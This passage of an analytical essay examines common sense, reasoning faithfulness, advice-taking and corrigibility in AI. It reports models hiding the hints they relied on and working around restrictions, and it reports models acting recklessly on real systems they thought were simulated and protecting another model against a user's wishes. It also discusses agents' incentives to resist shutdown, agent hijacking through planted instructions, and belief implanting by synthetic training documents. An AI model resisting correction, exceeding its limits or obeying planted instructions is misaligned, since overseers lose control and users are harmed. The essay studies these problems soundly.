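Interpretability research offers a way to study a model's reasons without relying on what the model writes. Researchers try to identify features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts, and then switch them off to see what changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses this method to check written reasoning. The researchers switch off features shared by the written reasoning and the computation behind the answer, then measure how far the answer's probability falls. A large fall is evidence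 that the concepts in the text took part in producing the answer.

This applies the change-the-belief test inside the network, and in principle it could also uncover a reason that the text leaves out. The results so far depend on the layer and the model. In two small Gemma models, the effect weakened in the early to middle layers and recovered towards the end, while in Qwen models it stayed steady. A feature is also less exact than an entry in a world model. Finding a feature for "bridge" would not show that the network believes a particular bridge is closed.

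### People invent reasons too

A critic may object that Brachman and Levesque are asking machines for something people can't do. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. The experiment's design and result closely resemble those of Anthropic's hint experiment.

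One reply is that people understand each other well enough to manage without perfect explanations. The Electrochemical Society's *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies* attributes trust between people to their similar ways of thinking, which let them infer one another's beliefs and desires from their actions. Self-driving cars don't make decisions the way people do, so such inferences about them are less reliable. Brachman also told TechTalks that people who do something stupid can think about it and avoid repeating it.

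People can also be questioned and held to account. If a driver claims to have braked for a dog, someone can ask where the dog was, and a witness may contradict the answer. Giving a reason also puts some pressure on the driver to act consistently with it next time. Language models can answer questions too, but Tudor and colleagues complain that the models give way too easily when users disagree, so further questioning may produce a new explanation instead of testing the old one. And since a car can't pay compensation, the company has to answer for it, which it can do properly only if it knows what went wrong.

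Engineers can run the same scene through a car's software a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a human driver. Machines may therefore be easier to test than people. So the objection defeats any demand for perfect self-knowledge, but not the demand for testable reasons.

### What an overseer can learn from an explanation

Explanations help an overseer only if they are true. If an agent's stated reasons don't control what it does, approving its plan because those reasons are sound provides little oversight. In a car, there is no time for approval. Alpamayo-R1 produces its reason and its path in 99 milliseconds, so the people who read its reasons will mostly be engineers and accident investigators.

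An overseer can still learn something from unfaithful reasoning. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, the overseer has good grounds to step in. The lack of such an admission is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating. Suppose that 100 of 200 answers depend on an improper hint, and that the model admits this in 25% of those cases, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never admits it falsely. The overseer catches 25 answers. Of the remaining 175, 75 still depend on the hint, so an answer with no admission has a 43% chance of depending on it, down only slightly from 50%. If training also teaches the model to leave out its admissions, their absence is even weaker evidence.

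## Taking advice, accepting correction and having acceptable goals

An overseer who finds that a system is acting on a false belief still has to correct that belief. Brachman and Levesque think people should be able to do this by telling the system something, as they would with a colleague, and that idea is almost as old as AI.

### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), proposed a program called the advice taker. It would store sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them, and if a conclusion was an instruction, the program would carry it out. People could improve its behaviour just by telling it about its situation and what they wanted from it, and would need to know very little about how the program worked or what it already knew.

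McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used this proposal to define common sense. A program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and "anything it is told". By this definition, a program with common sense can do much of what taking advice involves, so half of Brachman's fourth premise follows almost directly. Brachman and Levesque define common sense in terms of using everyday knowledge to achieve practical goals, so they still have to show that it is connected to taking advice.

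Programmers instruct computers mostly with commands, whereas people instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and adding a few commands to say what they want. McCarthy preferred descriptions because the listener can combine them with previous knowledge, and because their order matters less, which makes afterthoughts easier to add.

McCarthy also argued that in the alternatives, including the neural networks of the 1950s, a change in behaviour that people can describe in a few words may not correspond to any simple change in the machinery. He compared this to randomly changing a blueprint, which would usually produce a wart or parts that don't meet. Brachman and Levesque reprinted the paper in their 1985 anthology on knowledge representation, and Brachman's later doubts about neural networks closely resemble McCarthy's.

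### From advice to a change in behaviour

Brachman gave TechTarget two examples of advice that a driver could use but a trained network typically couldn't: "no right turn in this town" and the warning about a quirky traffic light.

In his 2024 lecture, Brachman called the ability to be influenced in this way "cognitive penetrability", a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. A mental process is penetrable if a person's beliefs can change how it works. Some parts of vision are not penetrable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Brachman told the Institute for Experiential AI that new observations and spoken guidance can influence both common sense and slower analysis, and that people may not notice how the guidance has changed what they do.

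For advice to work, a system has to get through five steps.

| Step | "There's no right turn in this town" | "There's something quirky about this light" |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the advice | The town bans right turns on red | This light sometimes behaves abnormally |
| Find the belief it concerns | Drivers may turn right on red after stopping | This light changes every two minutes |
| Revise the belief | Add an exception for this town | Become less sure of the timing, for this light only |
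| Carry through the consequences | Routes with right turns at lights will take longer | A long red light probably doesn't mean a parade |
| Act differently | Wait for green, until the car leaves town | Give up on a long red light sooner |

Taking advice requires everyday knowledge from the start. Taken literally, the first piece of advice bans all right turns, which would be a very strange law. An American driver would probably guess that it refers to turning right on red, which most of the country allows. The fourth step is the most open-ended because nobody can list all the consequences of a belief in advance.

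A readable store of beliefs makes the second step much easier, but it doesn't settle the third. Suppose a car believes that a bridge is closed because a roadside sign says so, and a passenger says the bridge is open. The passenger may be mistaken, the sign may be out of date, or the two may refer to different bridges. Logic shows that the car's beliefs now conflict, but not which one to give up. To decide, the car needs some idea of how often workers forget to remove signs.

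### Advice-taking in language models

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, Brachman told TechTarget that "you can't talk to" systems based on neural networks "about what they know". By 2024 his doubt was about the second step, isolating the relevant belief, though he told the Institute for Experiential AI that new research might make it possible.

Language models avoid this difficulty by processing advice together with the question, so nobody has to find and change a belief inside the network. For example, a user can tell a chatbot that a town bans right turns on red and then ask it to plan a route. This is already a form of advice-taking, and it works often enough that people rely on it every day.

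Advice works less well when it arrives in pieces, as it usually does between people. Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), found that models performed 39% worse on average across six kinds of task when they received instructions over several turns than when they received the same instructions all at once. The models tended to settle on an answer too early and then failed to recover when they got more information. Those models are now old, but the newer one in Jang's crash study also often failed to follow an instruction about which evidence to use.

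Advice given in a conversation also disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it. Many assistants now save notes and retrieve them later. A saved note is much like an entry in Brachman's world model, since a person can read, correct or delete it. But the system has to retrieve the right note at the right time and work out what follows from it. Hu, Wang and McAuley tested this in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) by giving systems long lists of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones. Some systems did reasonably well on questions about a single updated fact, but the systems in the main comparison got fewer than one in ten right when they had to work out the answer by combining several facts.

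Researchers have also tried to change beliefs inside the network. Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), found a small set of weights that affected a model's answer about a particular fact. They could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing these weights. This looks like the isolation Brachman asked for, but edited models are often inconsistent about what follows from the changed fact. A person who really believed the tower was in Rome would also change their mind about which railway station to use to get there.

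*Believe It or Not* (Slocum and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply models absorb facts that researchers implant in them. The tests included rough numerical estimates that depended on the fact through several logical steps, and direct challenges to the fact. Neither stating the fact in the prompt nor making targeted edits to the weights produced deep belief. Training the model on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often did, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

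This result counts against Brachman's assumption that a system must isolate a belief to revise it, because the successful method never located the belief. It changed the model in the way that living in a slightly different world might change a person. However, a passenger can't generate many documents and retrain the car on the spot, so the method suits developers better than users.

Self-driving cars are further behind than chatbots at taking advice. In the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the model's own written reasons had little effect on the path it chose. A passenger's advice might have as little effect if it were also given to the model as text.

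### Whose advice should count

A system that accepted everyone's advice would be worse than one that accepted none. Passengers may ask a car to run a red light because they are late, and a prankster may put a false road sign in front of it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes hijacking, the equivalent for software agents, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information. The instruction can reach the agent through a web page or email that its user asked it to read.

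McCarthy distinguishes statements from commands. How much a statement should count depends on how likely the speaker is to be right, so a car can slow down and check when a stranger reports a flood. Whether a command should count depends on the speaker's authority to give it, and the same stranger has no right to order the doors open. Some speakers have authority over only one matter. Passengers can choose the destination but can't change the speed limit, and a police officer can wave the car through a red light but can't send it to another city.

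Everyday knowledge helps a system recognise these roles, which gives Brachman another reason to connect advice-taking with common sense. But someone still has to decide what happens when legitimate advisers disagree, as when a car's owner wants it to keep moving and a fire chief wants it to stop. That is partly a legal question. False reports are also more dangerous for a fleet than for one driver, because one accepted centrally could misdirect hundreds of cars at once.

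### Being able to accept correction and being willing to

In their conference paper, Brachman and Levesque describe current AI as "fragile, inscrutable, incorrigible systems." By "incorrigible" they mean that people can't correct the systems by offering advice. AI safety researchers also talk about corrigibility, but they focus mainly on systems that could accept a correction and have a reason to resist it.

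In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps with its developers' attempts to change it or shut it down, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety mechanisms if they break, or at least reports the fault. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves its developers' ability to make corrections.

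An agent that simply pursues a goal will not usually behave like this. Suppose it expects to score 10 points by continuing to work and none if someone presses its off button. It can then gain up to 10 points by preventing the press. If its designers award 12 points for being shut down, the agent has an incentive to press the button itself. If they award exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between working and being shut down, so it has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues examined more careful versions of this idea and found none that met all their requirements.

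An agent can understand advice and still have an incentive to resist it. If it reasons well about consequences, it can work out that its developers' planned correction will stop it from achieving its current goal. Common sense could even help it find a plausible excuse for delay. A system also doesn't need to understand a correction for it to work, since people can adjust a thermostat that understands nothing.

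### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a reason for a machine to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let a person decide. The robot is trying to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is, so the person's decision gives it useful information.

Suppose a plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes will approve the plan only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

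Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. If the person does so with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 0.4. If the person is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission.

The threshold equals the probability that the plan is bad, so the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot would be by going ahead. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident in the plan.

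| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot's confidence is a problem when the robot is wrong, because a robot that is 99% sure of a bad plan has almost no reason to listen to the people who could stop it. Ryan Carey made a related point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that a system can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command when its programmers have given it a mistaken model of what people want.

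Waiting also has drawbacks, as Waymo's requests for human confirmation showed in the San Francisco blackout. If a delay takes 2 points off the result in the first example, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 20% instead of 40%. Soares and colleagues want a system to accept correction even when it calculates that refusing would be better. The off-switch game doesn't guarantee that, because the robot defers only when it expects deferring to produce a better result.

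### Common sense in the service of a bad goal

A hypothetical software sales agent has the goal of selling as much insurance as possible. It notices from a customer's repeated questions that she is confused, and it offers her the most expensive policy. When its manager asks why, it truthfully answers that confused customers are more likely to agree. If someone tells it that the customer is away until Monday, it calls on Tuesday. Few people would want this agent to act on its own, even though it uses everyday knowledge effectively, has real reasons for its actions and takes advice.

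Brachman and Levesque's definition does not exclude such a system, because it refers to "ordinary, practical goals" and selling insurance is one. Their two additional requirements for trust, having reasons and accepting advice, don't exclude it either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general point that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

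Brachman and Levesque discuss goals mainly as what makes common sense more than a calculator for facts. Their conference paper lists how common sense relates to goals, drives and priorities among the matters that their new science should investigate, but it does not discuss how to ensure that the goals are acceptable. In the first part of his 2024 answers, Brachman likewise mentions a system's goals without considering where they should come from. Levesque comes closer to the issue when he tells TechTarget that principles must "guide the behavior in the right way". The same article acknowledges that people with different ethical beliefs may react differently to the same problem, and Brachman says there that common sense "only takes you so far".

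Brachman could reply that many apparently bad goals are misunderstandings. A robot that knocks over a child while fetching coffee has taken an instruction too literally, and common sense would let it infer what the speaker left out. This is a good reply for badly worded instructions, but it doesn't help with the sales agent, which already understands that the customer would object if she were thinking clearly.

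Another advantage of Brachman and Levesque's design is that people can inspect a system's goals and replace a bad one, if the system stores them as readable entries that actually control its actions. In a neural network, goals may develop during training without anyone writing them down. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports cases in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The company has also reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in some of its earlier tests. Readable goals make the problem easier to find, but people still need a standard for judging which goals are acceptable.

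### Judgement and limits in Anthropic's reports

Two reports from Anthropic in autumn 2026 show why it can be hard to tell a lack of common sense from a lack of restraint. The September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concerns models that entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. It has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

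Poor judgement is a large part of this case. The models had accepted a false statement from the people in charge and needed to revise that belief when the evidence changed, which is what Brachman and Levesque expect common sense to do. But recklessness is also a failure of restraint, because a cautious agent unsure whether a system was real would have stopped to ask.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, gives stronger evidence of models failing to accept limits. In most of the cases it covers, the model encountered a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Poor judgement may also have contributed, since a system that doesn't understand a restriction's purpose may treat it like any other technical obstacle. But if a model can correctly explain that a restriction applies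 to it and still gets around it, more everyday knowledge is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Whether to allow autonomy at all

In 2023, Brachman and 18 other current, former and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence signed an association letter on the risks of AI, offering what they called a balanced perspective. They list the dangers of errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. The signatories ask for more research on safety and reliability, and suggest that AI could help provide trusted oversight. They mention longer-term effects, but not the possibility that people lose control of AI systems or that systems have unacceptable goals. The letter could include only what all 19 agreed on, so these omissions are weak evidence of Brachman's own views.

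Brachman objects to releasing autonomous systems that lack common sense, not to autonomy itself. Mitchell and colleagues object to full autonomy even for a future system with human-level general intelligence, and want people always to keep some control over it. They compare five levels of agent. The lowest is a program whose output doesn't affect what happens next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code. They judge that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems that people can reliably override.

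One example from Mitchell and colleagues is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Brachman could use the same example to argue that the computers lacked common sense. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people should stay in control because even well-designed systems can fail disastrously for trivial reasons.

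Brachman disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues less than it seems, because they define autonomy differently. Brachman calls a system autonomous if it runs without direct human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A driverless car with fixed software would be autonomous by Brachman's definition but not fully autonomous by theirs, so both could accept it if it had common sense.

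Brachman does disagree with Mitchell and colleagues about an agent that has common sense and can also rewrite the limits on its own behaviour. Brachman's stated condition would let such an agent act alone, but Mitchell and colleagues would not, because it could override human control. Their claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy is too strong, since they also say that more autonomous agents could be more helpful and efficient. But their case for caution doesn't depend on that claim. An agent with common sense may still have a bad goal, and being able to stop it gives people some protection if its designers have made a mistake.
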